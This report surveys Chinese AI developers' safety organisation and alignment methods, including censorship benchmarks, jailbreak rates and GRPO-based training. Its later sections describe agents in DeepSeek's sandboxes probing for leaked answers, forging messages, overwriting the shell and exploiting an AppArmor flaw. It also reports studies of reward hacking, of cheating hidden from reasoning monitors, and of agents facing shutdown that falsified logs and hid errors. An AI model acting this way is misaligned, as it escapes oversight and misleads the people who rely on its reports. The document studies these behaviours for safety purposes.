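Other tests fit this ranking for Zhipu, at least in English, but not for Moonshot. In April 2026 CEIAS, an Asian studies institute in Bratislava, asked four models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. An answer failed if it was largely about China instead of the place in the question. The first two columns below cover the ten most sensitive topics.

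| Model | Failures in English | Failures in Chinese | Failures on Taiwan, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 8% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% | 97.5% |

When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. CEIAS asked each question only once per language, through OpenRouter, and had Claude score the answers, so small differences mean little. But the difference for Kimi is not small, and it is consistent with CAISI's Chinese-language score and the number of blocks that Ablove and colleagues counted.

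Qwen's results depend heavily on the subject. It seldom brought China into answers about other countries, yet it answered a question about Taiwan's food with a lecture on sovereignty. The companies' models also avoid answering in different ways. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that DeepSeek refused most often, while Ernie and Qwen wrote longer answers that were sometimes completely misleading. There is less evidence on Tencent and MiniMax. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) included both in a group of five chatbots that failed to give accurate information 60 percent of the time when asked about false claims promoted by Beijing.

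Besides culture, the differences could come from training data, lighter reinforcement learning or the system prompts that hosts add. Outsiders can't tell which of these matters most without access to the companies' training records. Yu noted in 2024 that DeepSeek had described a twenty-person group that wrote test cases for its safety training, more than she saw in its rivals' reports.

### Does political control make models safer in other ways?

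Political compliance systems might also help block other dangerous content, because a company that already has reviewers, banks of test questions and classifiers running on every message can add bomb-making or malware to the list with fairly little extra work. Some tools already cover several kinds of content. Pan and Xu note that during the CAC's 2025 campaign, the companies 360 and DeepInsight improved their language-recognition models to block both political and pornographic material. Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance had spent years building moderation systems before they launched chatbots.

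Political filters mostly look for particular names and topics, and a dangerous request may contain neither. Someone building a cyberweapon, for example, can ask for help one ordinary programming step at a time. The service's filters also don't apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model themselves. The China Media Project argues that the standards for filing are very far from what Western developers mean by safety. One Chinese developer told China Chatbot's author that the main difficulty with AI agents was stopping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had built its own safety framework for that problem, drawing on work by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models.

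Liu and colleagues compared 58 political requests with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The difference between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests, which would suggest that the Chinese models' extra caution is mainly political. But the result is fragile. Randomly relabelling the eight models produced a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the gap disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

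They also found that models that refused more political requests were no harder to trick. Automated rewording got answers to 74.5 percent of the requests that Chinese models had first refused in English. These results are preliminary and cover political requests, so they don't show how well refusals about weapons would hold. CAISI's test of R1-0528, a heavily censored model, is more relevant to that question. The model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak.

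Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the clearest case of a model with strict political controls but little protection against other misuse. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will assist information operations, and includes 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. Kimi K3's compliance was 64 percentage points lower on these than on harmless political claims, and Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 prompts before the model could answer. Yet British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Political censorship like Moonshot's can make a model look safer than it is on benchmarks that reward refusals.

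Political training may make some ordinary work less safe. CEIAS cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which R1 wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time. Severe vulnerabilities became up to 50 percent more likely when the prompt mentioned a politically sensitive detail, such as that the code was for use in Tibet, even though the programming task had nothing to do with politics.

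## Which company units do the safety work?

The large Chinese internet companies gave most of their AI safety work to departments that already policed their shops, payment systems and social networks. In October 2026 the state-backed newspaper The Paper reported, according to DoNews, that safety and alignment work on models had mostly belonged to each company's general security and compliance system. ByteDance has partly departed from this pattern by setting up a safety department inside the laboratory that trains its models. The start-ups never had large security departments to draw on, and it is harder to tell who does their safety work.

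### The older security departments

Large internet companies employ security researchers to find vulnerabilities, risk-control staff to catch fraud and stolen accounts, and reviewers to take down illegal posts. Once chatbots appeared, the security researchers could attack the models, the risk-control engineers could build classifiers for prompts and answers, and the reviewers could grade the test answers that the filing rules require.

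| Company | Unit | Work before generative AI | Work on generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | AAIG, an AI governance laboratory with roots in the security department | Spotting counterfeit and banned goods | Safety training, test sets, guardrail models |
| Tencent | Zhuque Lab, in the Security Platform Department | Mock attacks on Tencent's own systems | A scanner for flaws in AI software; detectors for AI-generated text and images |
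| Ant Group | Security and risk-control teams | Blocking fraud on the payment service Alipay | Tianjian (蚁天鉴), a platform that tests and filters models |
| Baidu | Baidu Security, including its X-Lab | Vulnerability research | Testing and filtering for its own and customers' models |

At Alibaba, research on detecting counterfeits led quite directly to research on language model safety. Sellers of counterfeits alter product photos slightly so that software won't recognise them, and Alibaba's security researchers studied how to make image classifiers resist this. Some of the same people later wrote *Oyster-I* (2025), on training a language model to give careful, useful answers to risky questions instead of flat refusals. So a security unit can do alignment research as well as filtering. But the Qwen team, which builds Alibaba's models, released its own guardrail model in 2025, and outsiders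 can't see how the two groups divide the work. Removing cyberattack data from Qwen4-Max must have involved whoever controls the training set, so the security department is unlikely to have done it alone.

Tencent has several security laboratories. One of them, Keen Security Lab, showed in 2019 that a few stickers on the road could steer a Tesla on Autopilot into the wrong lane. Zhuque Lab does more of the language-model work. Its open-source scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, looks for known vulnerabilities in the software around a model and can also try jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Zhuque's parent department belongs to Tencent's Technology and Engineering Group, which has also housed the Hunyuan model team. The testers and the model builders therefore shared a boss well below the chief executive, which should make it easier to settle disputes between them.

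Ant's risk-control staff were already doing the work most similar to chatbot safety. A payment system scores each transaction in a fraction of a second and then allows it, blocks it or requires more proof, and a guardrail model does much the same with messages. Ant's security chief, Wei Tao, had earlier run Baidu's X-Lab. X-Lab published *Advbox* (2020), a toolkit for generating inputs that fool neural networks, so Baidu too had people who knew how to attack AI systems before it had a chatbot.

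Huawei's arrangement grew out of selling telecoms equipment to governments and network operators that worried about backdoors. Huawei says that its head of cybersecurity reports to the chief executive, and that an internal laboratory, separate from product development, can stop a product from shipping if it fails a security check. Few safety teams anywhere have such power. It is not known whether the laboratory has ever used it on one of Huawei's Pangu language models. In its best-known model safety project, Huawei worked with Zhejiang University in 2025 to retrain DeepSeek's R1 to avoid harmful and politically sensitive answers.

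The other companies say much less about reporting lines.

### ByteDance's data department

ByteDance formed two departments in 2026 that English-language reports connect with AI safety, though the first mainly handles data. TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, reported in August on a new top-level department for "AI data and safety". Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, an English version of a story from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, calls it a unit for data and "security". "Safety" and "security" are probably both translations of the Chinese word *anquan*.

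The department ranks alongside Seed, which trains ByteDance's models, Flow, which makes AI products, and Douyin, the video app. Its head, Wang Yinglei (Adam Wang in some accounts), used to run platform responsibility and live streaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team of about 100 people that Fu Yue, one of TikTok's founding staff, set up in 2023. That team first served TikTok and the overseas version of the chatbot Doubao, then took over buying and checking training data for Seed. In June 2026 ByteDance began merging the team with other data teams across the company.

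Several people close to the department told 36Kr that its core job was to supply data for all of ByteDance's models. Staff set standards, buy data, generate synthetic examples, clean the results and judge their quality. Cheng links the expansion to ByteDance's refusal to train on the output of other companies' models, which means it needs more data of its own.

Fu's team included some security and compliance staff, and people who control training data can do a lot for safety, for instance by removing material on making pathogens before a model is trained on it. But neither report mentions such filtering. When 36Kr published its story, ByteDance had not answered its questions and was still working out the department's structure. Most of the department's roughly 1,000 staff do not belong in a count of ByteDance's safety researchers.

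### Seed's safety department

The name fits the second department much better. On October 13, 2026, The Paper reported an internal email announcing a unit called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Its head, Yan Lin, reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). When Wu arrived from Google in early 2025, he reported directly to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, according to South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. If he still does, Yan is two levels below the chief executive.

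Yan's first staff came from Seed's Responsible AI team and from part of its Chat team. The Chat team is probably the group that an earlier reorganisation, also covered by TechNode, had put in charge of post-training for consumer chatbots. These staff know how Seed's models are trained to answer, which few compliance officers do. Downsizing may also have contributed to the transfers, since the business outlet LatePost had reported in September that Doubao was shrinking its conversation team.

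Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) lists the five tasks the email gave the department: model specifications (written rules for how a model should behave), safety assessment, alignment training, protective systems and risk monitoring. In Caixin's *字节跳动单独设立大模型安全部门* (2026), ByteDance says it wants to make AI agents safer and to guard against frontier risks, including AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these descriptions mentions political content, although model specifications could easily include it.

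A day later Seed advertised for ten researchers to work in Beijing, Shanghai or San Jose, California. According to the notice, reported in 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026), Seed wants to find better safety training for every stage of a model's development: pre-training, "mid-training" on more selective data, fine-tuning on good examples, and reinforcement learning. It also plans to have models attack and defend against one another automatically. To handle unforeseen risks, the department is supposed to build ways to detect bad behaviour, stop it and trace its cause. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) adds that the research will cover tools for explaining model behaviour and environments for testing agents, and that Seed will seek independent tests and work with universities.

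Seed also promised the department computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. Taken literally, this would be a very large commitment, since a single large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. It could also mean only that each safety researcher will get about as much computing as a colleague who works on capabilities, in which case ten new researchers would use a small part of Seed's total. The notice gave no figure, so it is hard to hold ByteDance to the promise.

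ByteDance's products partly explain the timing of the new department. Wallstreetcn's *字节Seed单设安全部门* (2026) notes that Seed 2.1, launched in June, can handle files, use other software and carry out tasks with many steps. Doubao had 382 million active users that month. A model like Seed 2.1 can delete a file or send an email by mistake. In May, the CAC and other agencies had also issued guidance on agents, which says that users must keep the final decision and that agents must stay within the permissions they have been given. It also calls for attack detection and third-party testing. Wallstreetcn sees an overlap between this guidance and the department's tasks but doubts that regulation alone explains the move. Seed itself gave a commercial reason, saying that safety now decides whether a company can deploy its models at scale.

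Between mid-October and early December, no public account appeared of who had filled the department's ten posts or of any tests it had run. Seven weeks is a short time to recruit senior researchers, so the lack of news is weak evidence of how serious ByteDance is.

### Was it the first?

The Paper also reported that Seed was the first frontier AI laboratory in China to set up a separate safety and alignment department. Several outlets repeated the claim. AsiaOne attributed it to The Paper and itself said only that such a public disclosure was rare for a major Chinese developer.

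ByteDance Seed already listed Responsible AI as one of eight teams on its website, next to speech, vision and robotics, when Seed 2.0 was its newest language model. In October, Seed gave this existing team a higher rank, more staff and a wider set of tasks.

Other laboratories could also be called "first". Alibaba's AAIG does alignment research, but it is separate from the Qwen team. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed and trains its own models, had published more on frontier risks than ByteDance. In 2025 it issued a risk management framework with Concordia AI and published results from its own evaluations, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. It would have a good claim to being first if it counted as a frontier laboratory, but that is debatable because its models are much less prominent than the companies' models.

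So The Paper is probably right if the comparison covers only full departments in companies' model laboratories. Outsiders can't be sure, because Chinese developers don't publish complete organisation charts. DoNews's account of the story gives no source for the comparison beyond "it is understood".

### The start-ups

None of the five start-ups is known to have a named safety department or a chief safety officer. Their technical reports do little to identify one, because whole teams sign them. Moonshot signs its reports as the Kimi Team and Zhipu as the GLM Team, and MiniMax and StepFun have also signed reports collectively. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists contributors by job, under research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance, but has no heading for safety. The closest thing to a known safety unit at DeepSeek is the twenty-person group that wrote test cases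 for its safety training.

The start-ups still do some safety work. Briefs from Concordia AI in autumn 2026 covered DeepSeek's measures against reward hacking (when an agent finds ways to score well without doing the task), Moonshot's curbs on offensive cyber use of Kimi, and Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3. A small company may not need a department for this, because an engineer who notices reward hacking in a model's coding exercises may also have designed the reward and can change it.

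The drawback is that no one is specifically responsible for risks that don't interfere with ordinary development. Somebody will fix a model that cheats on coding exercises because the cheating makes it a worse product, but a model that gives out dangerous information about nerve agents still works well for nearly every customer. Zhipu agreed to address such risks in 2024, when it joined companies from several countries in the Seoul commitments, which include assigning roles and resources for safety. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled those commitments by October 2025, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. DeepSeek signed the Chinese pledge of December 2024 but did not join its second round.

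DeepSeek also received a failing grade in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses governance among other things. So did the American company xAI and France's Mistral. Weak safety organisation is therefore not unique to China, and all three companies were younger and smaller than their biggest competitors.

The ethics regulation of April 2026 may at least give each start-up a review committee. But the committee would read proposals, so the start-up would still need people who can test a model. The committee's members may also be managers with other full-time jobs.

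### What the choice of department changes

Suppose a model in training learns to break out of its test environment because doing so raises its score. A security department that receives the finished model may notice strange network traffic, and can then block it, tighten the model's permissions and add the case to its tests. The model will still tend to break out, and may find another way. A safety team inside the laboratory can search saved copies of the model for the point at which the behaviour began, change the reward and rerun that part of the training. This requires access to the saved copies and the reward code, as well as enough computing power, so Seed's promise of resources matters more than the department's title.

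Suppose instead that criminals use prompt injection to make Doubao's agent leak passwords. The security department will probably notice first, because it watches live traffic and knows how such criminals work. It can also block the offending web pages within minutes, while retraining a model takes much longer. Wallstreetcn cites a list of the main risks of agents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, including hijacked goals, misused tools, abused permissions and poisoned memory. Companies have to deal with these risks partly by controlling permissions and monitoring the agent's actions, which is ordinary security work.

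Security departments also know how to handle emergencies. A TC260 guide on AI incidents, described by AI Safety in China, calls for companies to have response teams, rules on when to alert senior managers, regular drills and up-to-date test libraries. It ranks incidents on four levels and places a mass leak of sensitive personal data, for example, on the second highest. Companies like Tencent and Ant already have staff on call around the clock for such emergencies, while a department of research scientists would have to set all of this up from scratch.

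The main argument against having security departments handle safety is that they mostly measure harms that happen often. Risk-control staff are good at dealing with these harms. They have records of thousands of frauds, can calculate what each type costs, and can see whether losses fell after a new filter was added. They have no such record for a model that helps someone release a pathogen or one that deceives its developers. A department that sets its priorities by last quarter's incidents will rank these dangers near the bottom, however capable its staff are. Content rules add to this problem because a failed filing does immediate and visible harm to the company.

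Those rules give compliance staff some power over launches, because a chatbot that fails its assessment can't be released on schedule. Researchers who find a dangerous capability have no such rule to rely on and must persuade a manager.

At ByteDance that manager is Wu, who is also responsible for making Seed's models competitive. Yan's department is inside the laboratory, close enough to the training runs to fix problems at their source. The weakness of this arrangement is that to hold back a model, the department must ask Wu, who perhaps has the most to lose from the delay. A security department under a different executive can object more freely, as Huawei's product-testing laboratory is supposed to do. A company could combine the two arrangements by keeping researchers in the laboratory, giving monitoring and emergency response to the security department, and having someone above both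 decide on releases. ByteDance has not disclosed whether the new department takes part in release reviews, or can demand further tests or suspend a feature.

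## Which alignment methods have Chinese companies published?

Developers have to turn rules and preferences into something a model can learn from. They usually begin with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good sample answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

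A simple program can often check the result and give the reward for mathematics or code. Developers need a judge for qualities such as politeness or harmlessness. The judge can be a reward model, which is a network trained on examples of better and worse answers, or an ordinary language model that marks answers against written criteria.

Chinese companies have published some of the most widely used methods for alignment training. Most of these methods make models more capable, and far fewer are mainly meant to limit harm.

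### How GRPO works

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and used it to train a small model to do mathematics. The older method, PPO, usually needs a second network, called the critic, to predict how well the model will do, so that an answer is credited only for doing better than predicted. GRPO saves memory by dropping the critic and instead compares several answers to the same question with one another.

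Suppose the model answers a question four times, and a checker gives the answers rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Each answer then gets an "advantage", which sets how strongly the training encourages or discourages it:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
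|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Second | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Fourth | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

Training makes the first and fourth answers more likely and the other two less likely. If all four had been right, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

The advantages go into an objective that the training tries to make as large as possible. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to play Go, gives it in full. In simpler notation it is:

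J = average of min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A] − βD

Here ρ is a token's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The formula averages over the tokens in each answer, then over the answers.

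Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in the first answer becomes 30 percent more likely, so ρ is 1.3. The advantage is +1, so the two terms are 1.3 and 1.2, and the formula takes the smaller. Raising the probability beyond 1.2 times its old value therefore doesn't increase the result. Now suppose a token in the second answer, whose advantage is −1, becomes 30 percent less likely. The terms are −0.7 and −0.8, and the formula takes −0.8, so lowering the probability below 0.8 times its old value doesn't increase the result either. But if that token becomes 30 percent more likely, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2, and the formula takes −1.3. Clipping keeps a handful of answers from changing the model too much, but it doesn't limit the penalty for a change in the wrong direction.

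The method has known distortions. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the method's estimates depend on group size and on how varied the rewards are, and that earlier researchers found a bias towards longer answers. One cause of this bias is that the method averages over tokens, so the penalty per token is smaller for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens than for one of 100. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), removing that step would give less weight to hard questions that the model solved only once or twice, although the model may have a lot to learn from them.

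Other Chinese companies soon published changes to GRPO.

| Method (all 2025) | Company | Main change | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | ByteDance, with Tsinghua University | Lets probabilities rise further than they may fall; skips questions whose answers all score the same | Beat an earlier DeepSeek result on a mathematics competition in half the training steps |
| GSPO | Alibaba | Compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens | Steadier training of very large models |
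| CISPO | MiniMax | Limits a token's weight instead of ignoring the token once it passes the limit | Matched DAPO in half the steps |

None of these formulas includes a term for safety, so what the model learns depends on where the rewards come from. If the question above were how to make a nerve agent, and a safety judge gave 1 to each refusal, the same arithmetic would teach the model to refuse. If it were a programming task, and the model had got the point for its fourth answer by copying a solution left in by mistake, that answer would get the same +1 as the one it worked out itself.

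### Rewards for harmlessness

DeepSeek's recipe for its reasoning model R1 used both rules and reward models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have kept up to date, describes four stages:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on selected examples of long reasoning.
2. It ran GRPO on reasoning tasks, with rewards from rules alone.
3. It had the model write many answers, kept the best, mixed them with other material and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples.
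4. It ran GRPO again on all kinds of requests, and added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Safety rewards came last because a reward model is easier to exploit than a rule. A network trained to recognize good answers can give high scores to similar but bad ones, and with enough training, the model being scored will learn to produce them.

DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on about 66,000 pairs of answers in which one was clearly better, and its harmlessness reward model on about 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the harmlessness model also scored the reasoning before it. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because it had seen that longer use led to reward hacking.

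In its own tests, DeepSeek found R1's built-in safety to be moderate. The company acknowledged in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that jailbreaks could still draw out plans for making explosives, and that R1's better reasoning could make such plans more workable. It also warned that further fine-tuning could weaken a public model's safeguards.

Zhipu published an earlier version of preference training in 2024. Annotators compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, Zhipu trained a reward model on their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the chatbot ChatGLM. The researchers also had to correct the reward model's bias toward long answers. Zhipu reported about 15 percent more wins in comparisons with a version that had only been fine-tuned. The comparisons covered general Chinese-language tasks, so they show that people liked the answers better but provide little evidence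 about how ChatGLM handles dangerous requests.

### Models as judges

In 2025 DeepSeek and Tsinghua University published a generative reward model, which writes out its judgement. Reward models that output only a number give no reasons and may work badly on unfamiliar kinds of request. The generative model first lists principles that suit the question, then uses them to criticise and score each answer. Its developers ran it up to 32 times on the same answers and added up the scores, using a smaller model to filter out poor critiques. With 32 runs, a 27-billion-parameter version performed about as well as a 671-billion-parameter version that ran once. Writing so much text takes more computation, and the model was still weaker than some rivals on tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek later used a generative reward model with criteria for each prompt to train V3.2 on general tasks.

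Moonshot had its Kimi K2 model judge its own answers. According to the company's 2025 report, K2 wrote several answers to a request, then acted as a critic, comparing them in pairs against a rubric, a list of written criteria. Moonshot used the results as the reward in training. It kept updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers so that its judgement would keep up with the model it was judging. The main criteria were clarity, engaging conversation and objectivity. To block common tricks, two further rules barred an answer from opening with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why it was a good answer.

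Moonshot admitted that this rubric could favour confident answers when some doubt would be more honest. Most of the criteria also concern whether a conversation is pleasant and useful, so a clear, objective explanation of how to culture a pathogen would score well.

Moonshot trained K2 separately for such cases. Staff wrote starting prompts about risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination, and an attacking model rewrote them into jailbreaks. K2 answered, and a judge marked each answer pass or fail. This automated red-teaming feeds directly into training and can produce far more attacks than people could write, but it will tend to miss dangers the starting prompts don't cover. The examples Moonshot named are also closer to content safety than to frontier safety.

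Researchers at Tencent AI Lab and two American universities showed in 2025 that several language models used as judges accepted a bare colon, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer to a mathematics question. On some tests, the judges accepted such empty answers up to 80 percent of the time. The researchers had noticed the problem when a training run collapsed because the model had learned to write little besides these empty answers. To fix it, they cut 20,000 model answers down to their opening sentences, labelled these fragments as wrong and trained a new judge on them. The new judge almost never accepted the empty answers they tested.

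ByteDance and MiniMax reported related problems with the models that score answers during training. For Seed1.5-Thinking, ByteDance replaced a verifier that gave an immediate verdict with one that reasoned first, and accuracy on a set of human-checked cases rose from 82.7 to 99.3 percent. MiniMax found that its generative reward model tended to give long answers higher scores, so engineers watched for answers that grew longer without getting better and recalibrated the reward model during training. This work makes rewards more accurate, which any safety training needs, but both companies presented it mainly as a way to improve reasoning.

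### Alibaba's alternative to refusal

Alibaba's *Oyster-I* aims to teach models to respond constructively to people who ask risky questions, whereas most safety training treats them as possible attackers and teaches the model to refuse. *Oyster-I* argues that many of these people are in distress or don't know the danger, and that a flat refusal may send them to a worse source. Someone who asks how many sleeping pills are fatal, for example, needs a reply that withholds the number and helps them stay safe.

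To train the model to give such replies, the researchers had it consider who might be asking, what harm an answer could do and how the person might react to it. They used written feedback to revise its reasoning steps and trained it on the improved examples. They reported that it was the safest of the open models they compared, with a score close to GPT-5's for constructive answers and resistance to jailbreaks close to that of OpenAI's o1.

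The researchers created the test of constructive answers themselves, so the comparison with GPT-5 needs outside confirmation. A model that tries to help everyone who asks about poisons will also sometimes misjudge who is asking, and a partial answer helps a patient attacker more than a refusal does. The method suits self-harm or medical questions better than questions about weapons, where one mistake could do serious harm.

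### Agents that cheat on their tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often agents resort to reward hacking by giving models tasks with tools and opportunities to cheat. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training was mainly fine-tuning, cheated 0.6 percent of the time. R1-Zero, a research model that DeepSeek trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone, cheated 13.9 percent of the time. The models' post-training differed in more than one way, so the comparison can't prove that reinforcement learning caused the difference. But OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern, with GPT-4o cheating 0.9 percent of the time and the reasoning model o1 cheating 6.8 percent of the time.

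In September 2026, DeepSeek published *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a detailed account of its experience with the platform it uses to train and test agents. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with the files and tools for its task. One unit of the platform creates about 3 million sandboxes a day, and DeepSeek has used the platform for models from V3.2 to V4.1.

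Agents searched the platform's log files for leftover answers. They sent messages forged to look like user requests to the program that runs commands in the sandbox. Some tried to overwrite the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, to get around checks or slip commands into later sessions. Others scanned the network for servers that might hold a finished solution, or installed a newer release of a software package because it already contained the function they had been told to write.

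After DeepSeek restricted access to files and internal connections, one agent tried to get around this with an obscure disk command that swaps the contents of two files. If the swap had worked, the agent could have read a protected file under another name. Instead, the command corrupted the file system's records and forced a shutdown.

Other damage was accidental. One agent searched every file on the machine for a piece of text, reached a special system file and triggered a bug that crashed the operating system's kernel. Another was supposed to attack a separate target machine, but ran the attack in its own sandbox and crashed the sandbox instead. A third started a command that prints the letter "y" forever, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of output.

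DeepSeek first guards against cheating when it builds its training tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on its newest model, AI agents now build many of the coding tasks. One agent designs the task, and another sets up the environment and removes traces of the solution. Several more agents attempt the task. An inspector reads their work to find errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes them. DeepSeek checks a task again each time it uses the task in a new training run, because the new attempts may reveal a loophole. The agents that build environments use different accounts from the agents that train in them.

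The platform adds two kinds of access control. AppArmor, a Linux security tool, limits which files and internal connections an agent's programs can use, even when the agent has full administrator rights inside its sandbox. Network filters block all addresses except those on a list, which DeepSeek can change during a task. For example, an agent might be allowed to download Python packages but not JavaScript ones.

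An agent gets no reward for trying a blocked shortcut. In a group of four attempts, the agent that spent its time on the locked log file will probably score 0, and if any of the others succeed, GRPO will make the failed approach less likely. DeepSeek also treats a crashed environment as a failed attempt and sends the training system what it calls a "repercussion" signal. This should teach agents to avoid damaging the machines they work on, even by accident.

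These defences can't stop cheating that nobody has noticed, which still receives the full reward. If the easy shortcuts are closed, training could reward subtler ones. Huang and colleagues write that checks on the final output cannot reliably show whether an agent solved the task as intended, and that their controls address only part of the problem. The tools also have flaws, and DeepSeek found agents exploiting recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including one in AppArmor.

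It is also unclear how well the measures work. Huang and colleagues tested the platform's speed and memory use in detail but did not evaluate the access controls, so they give no rate of cheating before and after the controls were added. When DeepSeek tested V4.1-Flash, it cut off internet access for coding agents and deleted old project histories and stored packages, but still saw the model searching for exploits. In one cybersecurity test, the model decompiled core Ubuntu Linux packages to find the vulnerabilities.

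DeepSeek had practical reasons for this work, since cheating spoils training data and makes test scores meaningless, and crashes waste computing time. But TC260 warned of very similar behaviour in its framework the same month, describing models that break out of closed environments to raise their scores. Few developers anywhere have published such specific examples from their own training runs, and other companies can use them to check their systems.

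### Oversight and interpretability

According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu looks for cheating in the reasoning that GLM-5.3 writes before it acts. Zhipu does this on its own platforms, where it also runs a classifier on users' requests.

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites research in which the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the exploit in 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes. The models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, so a monitor that looks only for admissions of cheating would miss many of these episodes.

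R1's training may have made this kind of monitoring harder, because its harmlessness reward also scored the reasoning. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating in its reasoning learned to keep cheating without writing about it. DeepSeek had a good reason to score the reasoning, since R1's users could read it and might find dangerous instructions there. But a developer that wants to use the reasoning as evidence should be careful about training it to look harmless. Zhipu hasn't published how it handles this for GLM-5.3.

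Company researchers have also studied misbehaviour directly, usually with universities. AI Safety in China lists *The Missing Half*, a February 2026 paper by Tsinghua University, Tencent and others on harm that a model does during training even though the reward does not require it. For example, a model might inflate its own accuracy in the training logs. Standard safety tests examine the finished model, so they could miss this behaviour.

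In another paper on the newsletter's list, researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, the state-owned phone operator, put ten leading models in situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors, and agents that served a particular client bent the rules in that client's favour. Models with stronger reasoning did not misbehave less overall. They deceived less but broke rules more openly and gave reasons for it. The rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because the scenarios left no honest way to complete the task.

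The leading companies have published nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, that other developers have adopted in the way they adopted GRPO. The two papers on the newsletter's spring list that deal most directly with models' internal mechanisms were led by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peking University rather than by companies, though the list is only a selection.

### More capable, more obedient or less harmful?

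Some alignment research makes a model more obedient without making it any safer. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash to follow a setting for how hard it should think, from 1 to 100. During training, the model answers each question at several settings, and GRPO compares only answers written at the same setting. Long reasoning costs points, and the penalty per token shrinks exponentially as the setting rises:

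k(b) = k₀ exp(−(b − b_min) ÷ τ)

Here b is the setting, b_min is the lowest setting used in training, k₀ is the penalty at that lowest setting, and τ controls how fast the penalty falls. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased the model's average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 percent, while coding and reasoning answers became about two and a half times as long. The method is alignment in the sense that the model does what its user asks, and it works equally well when the user asks for malware.

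Post-training can also make a model more dangerous, for example by improving its cybersecurity skills, as happened with GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 15.3 percent of the tasks in ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, compared with 1.8 percent for V4-Flash. Part of that gain must come from its new, larger base model. In its report, DeepSeek responds to these results by encouraging responsible use of the model, such as for defensive research.

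Of the methods described here, only R1's harmlessness reward, Moonshot's automated attacks and *Oyster-I* are mainly meant to prevent harmful answers. DeepSeek's measures against reward hacking both limit harm and improve training. The rest, including GRPO and its successors, the verifiers and most of the rubrics, mainly make models more capable, more pleasant or more obedient. By this rough count, well under half of the companies' published post-training work is about limiting harm, and most of that concerns content safety.

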